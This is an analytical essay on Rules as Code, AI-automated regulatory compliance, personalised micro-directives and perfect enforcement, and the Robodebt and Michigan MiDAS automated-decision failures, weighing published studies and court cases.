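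A single public version would save much of this work, but it would not automatically reduce errors. Suppose 200 pension providers each code the same tax rule, and each has a 5% chance of missing an exception. On average, ten get it wrong, and a customer who moves between providers may notice that their answers differ. If they all use one public version with the same 5% chance of error, the average number of wrong providers is still ten, but either all 200 are right or all 200 are wrong. If they are all wrong, their answers agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Sharing code therefore reduces errors only if the government checks it better than a typical company would, or if outsiders can find the mistakes.

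Publication makes outside checks easier. Diver describes a study of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, in which the Child Poverty Action Group found that the rules in the software differed from the legislation. If the government had published the code, the charity could have run the details of hundreds of typical claimants through it and compared the results with the regulations.

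Coding can also expose gaps in a law. In early 2020, a Canadian team of lawyers, drafters and developers spent eight weeks coding the rules on holiday pay, chosen because they were narrow and precise. Mohun and Roberts report that the regulations didn't specify how medical leave affects holiday pay, which employers need to know to calculate the amount. The regulations were already in force, but if their drafters had coded them while writing, they could have filled the gap by adding a sentence.

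Executable law also lets people estimate the effects of a change before voting on it. France's OpenFisca, which began in 2011, is a public collection of coded tax and benefit rules. LexImpact, a tool built on it, lets members of parliament simulate changes to the income tax and see how they would affect taxpayers. A research institute used the same coded rules to analyse France's 2019 budget. For these uses, the code must be accurate enough for a forecast, but it doesn't need any legal status.

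The OECD adds a newer argument, that official code would give AI systems a checkable source to rely on. An LLM asked about the tax on a house sale now interprets whatever text it retrieves or learned in training. With official code, it could collect the dates and amounts from the seller, run the calculation and cite the provision behind each step. If New York's chatbot had used a coded version of the city's rules, it would have been less likely to wrongly advise shops that they could refuse cash.

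Turning the facts into inputs would still require some legal interpretation. Suppose the seller slept in the house four nights a week and at her partner's flat the other three. Whether the house was her "main home" is a legal question, and an LLM that ticked "yes" for her would have answered it before the official code ran.

### What the programmes have measured

In 2020, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that used Rules as Code on a large scale. More governments have tried it since, but they have mostly reported how much they did and rarely whether the law worked better as a result.

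New Zealand started the movement in 2018 with a three-week exercise called Better Rules. Policy staff, drafters and programmers worked together on one part of one statute and concluded that teams like theirs could put policies into effect faster. That may be true, but such a short, narrow exercise can't establish it. The team also found that rules are hard to code when the policy was made without coding in mind. The business ministry later took over the work.

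New South Wales followed in 2020 with a coded version of its community gaming regulation, which covers raffles and similar fundraising, so that clubs and charities could check online which conditions applied to them. There seems to be no published study of whether they then broke the rules less often.

By 2018, OpenFisca contained 3,963 coded elements of French law, and a website that used it, Mes Aides, could check a person's eligibility for 30 benefits in under seven minutes. The site was meant to reach people who miss out on benefits because they don't know about them. To tell whether it succeeded, the government would need to know how many users went on to claim, how many of them would have claimed anyway, and how often the benefits office agreed with the site.

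The largest system belongs to the Dutch tax administration, which has used this approach since 2008. *Rules as Code in practice* (Lindqvist, 2026) reports that the agency's rule-based systems process more than 50 million decisions a year. Staff write the rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that tax specialists can read and computers can run. Each rule states a result and its conditions. This is good evidence that executable law can work at scale inside one agency. However, the published figure measures volume, not accuracy, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean more than 50,000 wrong decisions a year. Tax is also an easy case, since most of the inputs are numbers that the agency already holds. Even there, according to Lindqvist, the Dutch have trouble with standards and with extending the method.

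Denmark changed how it drafts laws instead of coding them. Since 2018 a government secretariat has checked proposed legislation against seven principles, including simple and clear rules, consistent concepts across authorities and the possibility of automated processing. By 2020 it had issued 150 responses. That number doesn't show how many bills changed or whether the changes helped anyone.

Jersey's project, which started in 2023, has the narrowest aims. Its drafters want to record only the logic already on the page, meaning the "if", "and", "or" and "not" that connect a law's conditions, and to publish this as explanatory material. A government department could then add its own interpretation, a regulator its guidance, and a bank its procedures for accepting customers. Each layer adds assumptions that a court might reject, but keeping the layers separate would let the bank's lawyers see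 which assumptions came from the legislature's text and which from the regulator. CRLP's account explains this reasoning carefully but gives no results.

The claim that coding improves drafting would not be hard to test. A drafting office could plant known errors in twenty old bills, give ten to drafters who also code them and ten to drafters who review the text as usual, and then swap the bills. If the coders found many more errors in the same number of hours, the office would have a reason to pay for coding even if nobody used the finished program.

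### Germany's three-year trial

According to *Gesetze als Programmcode* (Hesse, 2026), Germany's digital ministers have agreed on a three-year Law as Code trial, due to start in early 2027, with federal, state and local governments taking part. The plans include a shared online workspace for coding rules, a coordinating office and training for staff. Software could apply the rules directly where the law leaves no discretion, and people would still decide other cases.

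One candidate method is Rulemapping, which draws a legal provision as a tree of conditions and exceptions that both people and computers can follow. *Drag-and-Drop Law*, from Germany's federal innovation agency SPRIND, attributes the method to a private company, the Rulemapping Group. The digital ministry is also examining alternatives, including AI agents, and invited bids for Law as Code software in June 2026 (BMDS's *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software sowie begleitender Unterstützungsleistungen* (2026)). One aim of Law as Code is to make governments less dependent on individual vendors. If only one company's product could edit the official version, the state would depend on that company to update the official version of its own laws.

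The trial will draw on a project in the state of Thuringia, which since October 2025 has used coded rules and AI to speed up building permits. The ministry says the project has successfully checked several dozen applications. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the software had handled 40 applications without an error, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%. "Successfully" could also mean, for example, that the software finished the check, that an official agreed with the result, or that the permit survived a neighbour's objection.

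Germany may not find out which, because nothing guarantees a rigorous evaluation. *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle* (Menhard, 2026) criticises a new federal law on testing technology in public administration for failing to meet scientific standards or the principle of transparency. It isn't clear whether the Law as Code trial will run under that law. Either way, the organisers could commit in advance to having a second team independently code a sample of the same provisions. They could then publish how often the two versions disagreed on real applications, which is the figure a government most needs before it calls one version official.

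Estimates of the effort also differ. *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy* (Rapson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) recommends pilot projects to the G7 countries and describes the upfront investment as minimal. That may be right for a single benefits calculator. For a whole legal system, the requirements listed in SPRIND's *Law as Code* include a common format, a way to translate laws in bulk, procedures for reviewing and authorising the code, a constitutional allocation of responsibility and permanent maintenance. Most of this does not yet exist.

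### Would parallel code become the law in practice?

Mireille Hildebrandt, who leads the COHUBICOL research project, argues that code can change the law without having any legal force. An official may accept the software's result out of automation bias, and a busy agency may come to depend on the software. The text is still the only binding law, but officials start from it in fewer and fewer decisions.

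Hildebrandt's deeper objection is that the gap between a rule and its application serves the rule of law. It protects people by letting an independent court decide what the rule means. Supporters of executable law often describe this gap as a defect to remove. But if the government that writes a rule also fixes how it applies to everyone, the government is judging its own case.

SPRIND's language gives some support to this worry. According to the OECD's consultation, which SPRIND initiated, Law as Code does not affect how anyone interprets the law. But on its own page, SPRIND asks whether the state should determine "with binding effect how our law is to be understood and applied digitally", and presents Law as Code as the way to do it. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a version of the law that prescribes how every agency and AI system should read it will affect interpretation,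 even if a court can later overrule it.

Mohun and Roberts reply that governments and companies already interpret the law in their software, so publishing an official version makes an existing practice public. This argument is strong for an agency's own code. A benefits office that uses software to refuse claims has the same power whether the software is secret or published, but claimants can challenge it more easily if it is published. The argument is weaker where no official reading existed before. Today a small landlord can ignore a software company's reading of tenancy law if her lawyer disagrees, but she would be much less willing to ignore one authorised by the state.

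The code's authority would depend largely on how hard it is to get a different answer. If a program refuses a grant in a second and an appeal takes eight months, most people will treat the refusal as final, but if they can have an official read the statute afresh within two weeks, the refusal is closer to a first opinion.

Diver uses a distinction drawn by Matthew Waddington, who leads the Jersey project, between asking what an act says and asking what a person's rights are. Jersey's method addresses only the first question, so it leaves out court decisions and general principles. A coded theft law, for example, would omit the rules that a young child can't commit the offence and that someone who acted under threat may have a defence. A lawyer would know to look for these rules, but a parent using an official website might not, so the site would have to warn users about what it leaves out.

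#### Who can read the code?

Few people can read code, and Diver warns that making it look like ordinary language can create a "mirage". Someone who reads a rule in RegelSpraak may think it is law, whose wording is open to argument, when it is a set of instructions that a computer will carry out in exactly one way. Diver suggests that official code should perhaps look more technical, so that nobody confuses it with the law.

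That suggestion has a drawback, because lawyers have to check the code, and law graduates in the Catala experiment missed a mistake even in fairly readable code. It seems better to keep the code as legible as possible and put the warning on the screen users see.

People can also test code without reading it. An advice charity that knows what fifty of its clients should receive can enter their details and look for wrong answers. Few citizens read statutes either, so the fair comparison is between a text that some lawyers understand and the same text with a program that charities, journalists and opposition parties can test. Diver's concern about a two-tier system still applies, because a company with good lawyers will argue about what the text means, while a claimant without a lawyer will probably accept the program's output.

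### Would legislators write for the computer?

If governments want laws that are easy to code, legislators may avoid policies that are hard to code. Hildebrandt suspects that legislatures may come to limit themselves to what code can handle. Diver points to a finding about planning ahead in Better Rules, which implies that at least some policy should be made with coding in mind. Denmark already asks its drafters whether they have looked for objective criteria that would allow automated processing.

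Suppose a childcare subsidy is for parents who "need help in order to work". A drafter who wants to automate decisions might change this to "parents who work at least 16 hours a week". The new rule is quicker to apply and more predictable, and many parents would prefer it. But a mother who works 14 hours because her son is often in hospital would lose the subsidy, and no official could make an exception for her.

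CRLP replies that code doesn't require anyone to remove such judgements, because a program can stop, ask an official whether the parent needs help, and continue from the answer. This is a good technical answer, but governments still have an incentive to remove the judgements, because each question takes up staff time. In Schmid (2026), in *Law as Code*, the German official responsible for the project lists staff shortages among the reasons for doing it. A ministry that codes its laws because it has too few staff will be tempted to write laws that require fewer judgements from officials.

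The pressure to write law that is easy to code could also make the law more complex, because such law, like the overlapping tax phase-outs, is not necessarily easy to read. A legislature that drafts for computers may replace short standards with long lists of thresholds and exceptions. But coding also pushes toward simpler law, because it exposes needless variation. A drafter who has to code five definitions of "income" may ask why one would not do, and Denmark's principle of consistent concepts encourages that question. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. A good test would be to compare the length, thresholds and discretionary wording of Danish bills from before and after 2018.

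### When the text and the code disagree

Under the OECD's definition, the text of the law prevails over the code, but the person affected may need a court to enforce this. Suppose a statute gives a heating grant to pensioners who "live alone", and the official code counts everyone registered at the address. A widow applies while her son is away at university but still registered at her home, and the program rejects her application. On appeal, a tribunal decides that she lives alone and she gets the grant, but the code will keep rejecting others in her position until somebody changes it.

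When a court finds the code wrong, somebody has to interpret the judgment in order to fix it. The tribunal may have written only that a student who comes home for the holidays does not count, leaving a programmer to decide what to do about a son on a six-month work placement or a daughter in the army. Diver sees a risk of circularity, since the court corrects the code in words and a coder, probably working for the government, decides what those words mean. Having judges write the code would avoid this, but few could do it, and they would be settling cases that nobody had yet argued before them.

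If the code were itself the law, the widow's position would be worse. She could not argue that the program had misread "live alone", because the legislature would have enacted the program's test and those words would only be a computer's summary of it. In a related point in favour of keeping the text, Schmid (2025) says that people can't debate the law without it.

Responsibility for corrections could follow the layers in Jersey's model. If the code has "or" where the statute has "and", the drafting office could fix it at once. If the department has chosen one of two reasonable readings, it should mark the point as disputed and show users both results until a court decides. Outsiders could help find mistakes. Anyone can propose changes to OpenFisca, and for a time Washington, D.C. published its laws on a website for programmers where residents could discuss them with officials. But someone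 with public authority would have to approve each change to official code, because it can alter what thousands of people receive.

Code does make it easier to find the other pensioners an agency wrongly refused because of a mistake. If the agency has kept each version of the code and the facts it used, it can rerun every old application, whereas someone would have to reread the files if the decisions had been made by hand. Mohun and Roberts leave open whether a government would be liable to people who relied on faulty official code, so the legislature should settle that before anyone is told to rely on the code.

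For these reasons, governments should start by publishing the code that agencies already use to make decisions, such as benefit and tax calculations. This would let people inspect a power the state already has without giving it a new one. Each decision letter could name the version of the code, list the facts it used and cite the provision behind the result. The widow could then see that her claim failed because of her son's registration and take the letter to the tribunal.

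## What follows if complying with regulation becomes nearly free?

Companies already use software for much of their legal compliance work, whether or not their government publishes official code. If AI takes over most of that work, the familiar objection that new regulation costs too much to comply with will weaken somewhat. How much it weakens depends on what companies' compliance spending pays for.

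### Paperwork costs and substantive costs

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O’Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates administrative costs, such as producing the paperwork a regulation requires, from substantive costs, such as redesigning a product to meet its standards. Suppose a clean-air rule costs a paint factory $60,000 a year in permits and reports and $900,000 a year in filters. Software that cut the cost of paperwork by 95% would save the factory $57,000 a year, or about 6% of the total. If a lender spends $60,000 on paperwork and $5,000 on website changes to comply with a rule that it publish its fees, the same software would save about 88% of the total.

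Published estimates of compliance costs often combine paperwork with physical work. Quality requirements for American nuclear plants add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. Some of that presumably pays for records, which AI could keep, and some for testing the steel, which AI couldn't do alone. The average American firm spends an estimated 1.34% of its labour costs on regulation-related tasks, which is the most it could save on labour if software did all of those tasks for free. Banks would save much more, since financial crime rules cost institutions in the US and Canada about $61 billion a year.

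Technology can also reduce the substantive costs of compliance, though automated report writing does not. Later estimates of the cost of the Obama administration's plan to cut power station emissions were well below the original ones, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper.

### Ohm's case for "compliance zero"

Ohm predicts that AI will push compliance costs so close to zero that lawmakers should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. By "burden" he means the work of complying, including work that needs skilled interpretation and judgement. This covers the lender's forms in the examples above. He excludes the cost of changing what an organisation does, such as the cost of the factory's filters. If a city bans facial recognition, the police may have to dismantle an expensive system and find other ways to investigate, and his forecast doesn't cover those costs.

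He argues in part that compliance is a simpler kind of legal work. American compliance degrees typically take one year, while a full law degree takes three. In controlled experiments, law students worked faster with AI tools and did better work on most tasks. These experiments are better evidence than the length of degrees, but they show AI helping a person rather than working unsupervised.

Ohm's longest example is the EU's AI Act, which is about as long as a novel. He matches each type of duty in the Act to something AI can already do. An LLM can write the technical documentation for a high-risk system and the instructions for its users, analyse the training data, and check code for security flaws. A video generator can make training films for staff. Ohm concludes that AI can partly or entirely automate every one of the Act's requirements. But partial automation could still leave people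 a lot of work, and he accepts that cybersecurity will still need experts for now. He also hasn't tested the claim by having an AI prepare a company's file and asking a regulator to check it.

Even supporters of automated compliance say much work remains. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. It proposes a program with two parts, an "Inspector" that checks whether an AI system complies and a "Mechanic" that repairs it if it doesn't. The Inspector would need complete, current information about the system's data, accuracy, human oversight and intended use. Some of this information would come from outside suppliers, and researchers haven't yet solved the problem of verifying it. Marino and Lane also designed a benchmark for such a program, because no one had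 specified how to measure whether it works.

Ohm responds to doubts about AI's reliability by arguing that if AI can't manage even routine compliance, that is a further reason to regulate it. This may justify stricter rules for AI companies, but it doesn't help a bakery that can't afford to follow a new labelling law.

### The LAION case

Ohm's most concrete evidence is a German copyright case that the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION, a non-profit association. In 2021 LAION made a list of 5.85 billion links to online images, with descriptions, that developers can use to train AI. It downloaded the images to check that they matched their descriptions. One was a preview of a photograph by Kneschke, from the website of a picture agency that banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like", according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training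 Copyright Case* (2026).

German law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically for patterns and other information. Copyright owners can opt out, but for works online the opt-out must be "machine-readable". The question was whether a sentence in ordinary language counts as machine-readable if an LLM can understand it.

Ohm writes that the Hamburg trial court accepted this argument in 2024, but the court only suggested it. It dismissed Kneschke's claim under a separate exception for scientific research and left open whether the general exception applied. In December 2025, the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, also ruled against Kneschke. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), it held that the general exception applied because the agency's opt-out was not machine-readable.

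The appeal court's reasoning does not rule out Ohm's argument. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that a program must be able to interpret an opt-out well enough to skip the protected content automatically, and that the court judged this by the technology of late 2021, before capable LLMs were widely available. According to the article, it is doubtful that a court would reach the same conclusion on similar facts from 2025. Elsewhere, a Danish court accepted a ban written in an ordinary web page, while a court in Amsterdam required an opt-out that automated systems could detect and process in practice.

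Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case in September 2026 and seemed ready to refer it to the EU's top court, according to *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026). The decision is due on 17 December, according to *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026), and may be a referral rather than a final ruling.

If the courts eventually adopt the trial court's suggestion, cheaper technology will have made the law more demanding. A company collecting images could no longer object that reading every website's terms is too much work. Checking each of LAION's links would cost $58,500 even at a thousandth of a cent per link, though a well-designed program would cost less because it would read each site's terms only once.

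The check would also involve legal interpretation. The agency banned "bots" but didn't mention data mining, so a program would have to decide whether the ban covered it. The company that wants the images would choose that program, and could choose one that interprets such bans narrowly.

### Delaying a regulation until AI can handle it

O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of Ohm's argument but expect compliance to remain more burdensome than he does. AI agents can't guard a data centre, some safety tests require people to attack a model by hand, and better software can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a company releases a model. Money and staff used for compliance also can't be used for anything else. Ohm mentions rules that require a board or an oversight committee to review something, but he thinks burdens like these will be small. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote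 in September 2025, which supports his forecast about documents but doesn't affect mandatory waiting periods.

O'Keefe and Frazier also disagree with Ohm about timing. Ohm wants lawmakers to stop worrying about compliance costs, but a firm has to pay this year's costs even if AI will do the work cheaply in three years. O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, propose a compromise they call an automatability trigger. The legislature would pass a regulation now, but the regulation would take effect only when AI can handle compliance cheaply.

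Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this takes human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford. The ban would therefore start one month after the US commerce secretary finds that an automated test exists which

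- can tell whether a model is covered, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each;
- is available to every affected company on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model;
- produces a summary that a person can easily review.

The numbers are only illustrations, but a trigger like this would limit the cost of the test for every company, whereas existing proposals mostly exempt smaller developers from paying. Software companies would also know that they would have customers if they built the test.

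The accuracy condition may be the hardest to meet. To be reasonably confident that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch them all. There may never be that many. False alarms are also a problem. If 2 of 200 models are dangerous, a test with a 1% false positive rate would also flag about two harmless ones, so about half the flagged models would be harmless.

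The test could also be dangerous, because someone trying to build a model that can design pathogens could use the results to guide training. In their shorter Lawfare article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in their sample text forces the secretary to make the finding, so an administration hostile to regulation could put it off for years.

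Whether the delay is safe depends mainly on whether AI can automate compliance before it becomes dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. But a specialised biology model might help design a pathogen without being able to automate compliance, so the trigger could come too late for risks like that.

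### An instruction for every situation

O'Keefe and Frazier also expect regulators to automate their side of the work. A company's AI could query a regulator's AI about whether a plan was lawful and get an answer almost at once. A regulator that answered every such question would in effect give each company its own instructions.

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) proposed that the legislature enact a broad goal and machines translate it into a simple command for each situation, which they call a micro-directive. A driver told to use "reasonable care" has to guess what that means in fog. A fixed limit of 50 km/h is clear, but it may be too fast on ice and needlessly slow on an empty road in June. With a micro-directive, the dashboard would show a limit set for that driver, road and moment.

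To see what the software would need, suppose the legislature wants to minimise the combined cost of travel time and crashes, and that crash costs per kilometre rise with the square of speed. At speed v, each kilometre then costs

a/v + bv²

where a is the value of an hour of the driver's time and b measures how dangerous the conditions are. The cost is lowest at

v = ∛(a / 2b)

If a is €15 and b is 0.00006, the limit is 50 km/h. Ice that makes crashes four times as costly lowers it to about 31 km/h. A new driver who is twice as dangerous as average has a limit of about 40 km/h on a dry road.

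Casey and Niblett claim that microdirectives offer the benefits of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. A driver guided by microdirectives knows what to do now, but she loses some ability to plan because she can't know on Monday how fast she may drive on Friday.

#### Who sets the goal?

Casey and Niblett write in *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* that every project of this kind has to answer two questions: which goal to choose, and how to tell people what the law requires of them.

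In the formula, the speed limit depends heavily on how officials value safety and drivers' time. If they double the cost they assign to deaths and injuries, the ordinary limit falls from 50 km/h to about 40. If they value each driver's time by her wages, someone who earns €30 an hour gets a limit of 63, so better-paid people are allowed to drive faster. Few legislators would vote for that openly, but it follows from a goal that sounds neutral. A legislature would therefore have to vote on the weights as well as the goal, and bar the software from using some facts.

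The software also needs a great deal of information about each driver, whereas a fixed speed limit needs only a sign. Endicott and Yeung describe "algorithmic regulation" as depending on continuously tracking people's behaviour through networked devices.

#### Contesting an instruction

Suppose the system misclassifies a wet road as icy and sets a limit of 31, and a driver is fined for driving 45. Under the old standard, she could argue that 45 was careful. If the instruction is the law, her care is irrelevant, and she has to show that the system was wrong about the road. For that she needs the sensor data and the software version running at the time.

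A legislature could preserve her old argument by treating the instruction as evidence of what reasonable care required and letting a court disagree. But then drivers would lose the certainty the dashboard number was meant to provide, because it would no longer be legally conclusive.

### When nobody can break the rule

A car that can detect the speed limit could report every violation or prevent the driver from speeding. Legal scholars call both approaches perfect enforcement, but they raise different problems.

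If every car reports its driver for speeding, existing penalties become much harsher. When police catch one speeding driver in a hundred, a €200 fine costs drivers an average of €2 per offence. With automatic reporting, the average is €200, though nobody has voted to increase the fine. A legislature could fix this by lowering fines when it introduces the technology.

Mistakes are harder to correct when the law makes an offence impossible than when it punishes the offence afterwards. If a car can't exceed the speed limit, a father driving a choking child to hospital can't speed and explain himself later. People also sometimes break a law to challenge it in court or protest against it. Widespread disobedience can show legislators that a rule is bad, and they lose that information if nobody can disobey.

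These objections matter less for some rules than for others. Few people would defend the freedom to drive drunk, so little of value is lost if a lock stops a drunk driver from starting the car. For speed limits, the car could let the driver override the limit but record the override and prompt her for a reason. That would stop most careless speeding and still let the father get to the hospital.

Some scholars ask whether control by code will replace law altogether. Ződi and Bódig respond to several of them in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* and think governments are more likely to face practical problems in balancing code against other ways of guiding behaviour. The speeding examples fit that view, since the right balance differs between a drunk driver and a frightened parent.

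### Meeting the form of a rule but not its purpose

Marino and Lane expect automated compliance to bring conduct closer to the letter of the law. This helps only if following the letter serves the law's purpose. The AI Act, for example, requires companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Ohm notes that many companies have made video tutorials for this. An AI could produce the video, send it to employees and record that they all opened it, and the company would have a complete compliance record even if nobody had learned anything.

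Kenneth Bamberger, an American law professor, criticised compliance software on similar grounds in 2010. Regulators had increasingly left firms to manage their own risks, and many firms bought software to help. Bamberger argued that programmers had to turn broad legal duties into things a computer could measure, and that managers then trusted the results without seeing what the software left out. He saw the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. LLMs can take in more context than that software could, but a manager who trusts their output without checking it still won't see what they left out.

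Paperwork can also be useful because it takes effort. An engineer who spends three days writing a risk assessment may notice a faulty valve. If an AI writes the assessment in a minute from the design documents, the regulator gets the same form, but the engineer may never notice the fault. Ohm cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. What is lost through such automation depends on how often people found problems while doing the assessments. An inspector could check whether the responsible manager still understands the main risks by asking for an explanation without the document.

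O'Keefe and Frazier suggest rewarding firms that use approved compliance software, perhaps with fewer inspections or a presumption that they have obeyed the law. Firms that mislead the software or manipulate it into approving them would lose these rewards. But fewer inspections would give regulators fewer chances to catch those firms.

### Many firms with the same mistake

A widely used compliance tool carries the same risk as shared official code, because one misreading of the law affects every firm that relies on it. If the tool misinterpreted an overtime rule, thousands of companies could underpay their workers.

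In Marino and Lane's design, the most serious error is a finding that a system complies when it doesn't, because the Mechanic then repairs nothing. If the regulator's software uses the same model as the firms' software, it may misread the rule in the same way and approve every firm. Agencies should therefore check a random sample of firms by some other method, such as having a lawyer read the rule and an inspector visit the site. Even a small sample would reveal a mistake that all the firms share.

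O'Keefe and Frazier would prefer regulators to approve compliance tools only if several vendors offer them, mainly to keep prices down. Competition would also help with errors, but only if the products don't all use the same LLM.

### Searching for loopholes

Software that can work out how to obey a law can also look for ways to avoid it. Ohm warns that complicated rules and AI-powered responses could together create "warrens of arbitrage, fraud, and unfair competition". Tax avoidance is the obvious use, because a lawful scheme can save a rich client millions.

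Many tax schemes combine steps that are each harmless, such as setting up a partnership, lending it money and selling a share at a loss. If there are 30 possible steps, they can form 24.3 million sequences of five. No adviser could examine them all, but a program could try a large share and report the ones that reduce the tax bill.

Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, who created the SARA tax dataset, have proposed using this ability on the government's behalf. Their tool, Shelter Check, would search for tax avoidance strategies so that legislators and officials could close gaps, ideally before a bill becomes law. The same search would be just as useful to a tax adviser. The government has an advantage while a bill is in draft, because it can close the gaps it finds before anyone can profit from them. Once the law is in force, the government has to find every scheme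 and get each correction through the legislature, while an adviser needs only one good scheme and has every reason to keep it secret.

Closing loopholes one at a time would also make the law longer, since each correction adds a condition or an exception that may create new gaps. If loopholes become easier to find, the law could become more complex even if legislators wanted to keep it simple. A general rule that disregards transactions with no real purpose except saving tax can stop many schemes without listing them. But such a rule is a standard, so a person or a machine still has to decide what counts as a real purpose.

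## Who is answerable when an automated rule is wrong?

A company whose compliance software misreads a rule still has to answer for breaking it. When a government's own software misapplies the law, the people it harms usually have to notice the mistake and persuade an agency or a court to correct it. This happened to hundreds of thousands of people in Australia and tens of thousands in Michigan. The programs in both cases mostly compared records and did arithmetic, and did not need modern AI.

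### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australian law reduces unemployment and similar benefits as a person's earnings rise, based on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office only has employers' figures for a whole year, or for whatever period the employer states. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared those figures with the earnings people had reported to it and asked them to explain any difference. If they didn't, or if they only confirmed the employer's total, the system spread the pay evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their real income.

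Suppose a simplified benefit pays $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income for the remaining thirteen fortnights of the year, and gets the full benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was on benefit | Actual | After averaging |
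|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the program demands $5,850, and a 10% penalty could bring that to $6,435.

Income averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady pay, and few people on benefits have it. According to Austaxpolicy, about 5% of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

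The department had used tax data before, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for an officer to check. Under Robodebt it sent 20,000 letters a week. People had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

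The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. These figures come from the official inquiry's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show who they were or how much they owed.

Compensation has taken longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that people received about A$112 million in 2022 and that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, twelve years after the online system began.

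### Why Robodebt lasted

In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal for the scheme that went to cabinet the following March didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed.

After that, the scheme survived several challenges:

- In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into it. Officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and he reported that the system's rules reflected the law accurately.
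- Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside a number of debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department dealt with those cases individually, didn't appeal and went on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other claimants couldn't easily use them.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The Department of Social Services never had it finalised or acted on it.
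- In 2019 a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping that this would end the case.

An appeal system that corrects only individual cases can leave a bad rule in use for years. Until November 2019, the department treated each successful challenge as a mistake about one person. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that month, two months after its most senior legal adviser said that averaged figures could not prove a debt.

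Holding individuals responsible has been difficult. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time and later prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because a criminal court could not have heard their key admissions.

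The commission's account shows how responsibility became unclear. The benefits proposal was one of 51 that Morrison's portfolio put into a single budget, and he relied on his department's assurance that it needed no legislation. His department relied on assurances from the department designing the program, whose compliance staff had not properly involved their own lawyers. The commission thinks competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped the scheme in its original form.

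### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan made a similar mistake and treated the results as fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for unemployment benefit fraud. The system produced about 50,000 fraud findings against about 40,000 people, some over claims dating back to 2007.

An initial state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That figure covers only the roughly 22,000 findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, though people often quote it for the whole system. Staff had some involvement in the other 28,000. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency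 making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had rechecked about half of those by May 2017 and reversed 47.5%. If that rate held for the rest, about 34,000 of the 50,000 findings were unsound. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, but that appears to be the total number accused, rightly or wrongly.

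In 72% of the staff-involved cases that were reversed, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Suppose a man earns a total of $6,500 in January and February, then loses his job and claims benefits in March. Averaged over the quarter's thirteen weeks, his pay is $500 a week, so he seems to have been working in March and hiding it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so a few of the people it cleared may have been overpaid.

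A clerk could have exposed the problem by checking a random sample of 20 computer-only findings before the state sent any letters. If 93% of all such findings were wrong, the sample would have contained about 19 wrong ones.

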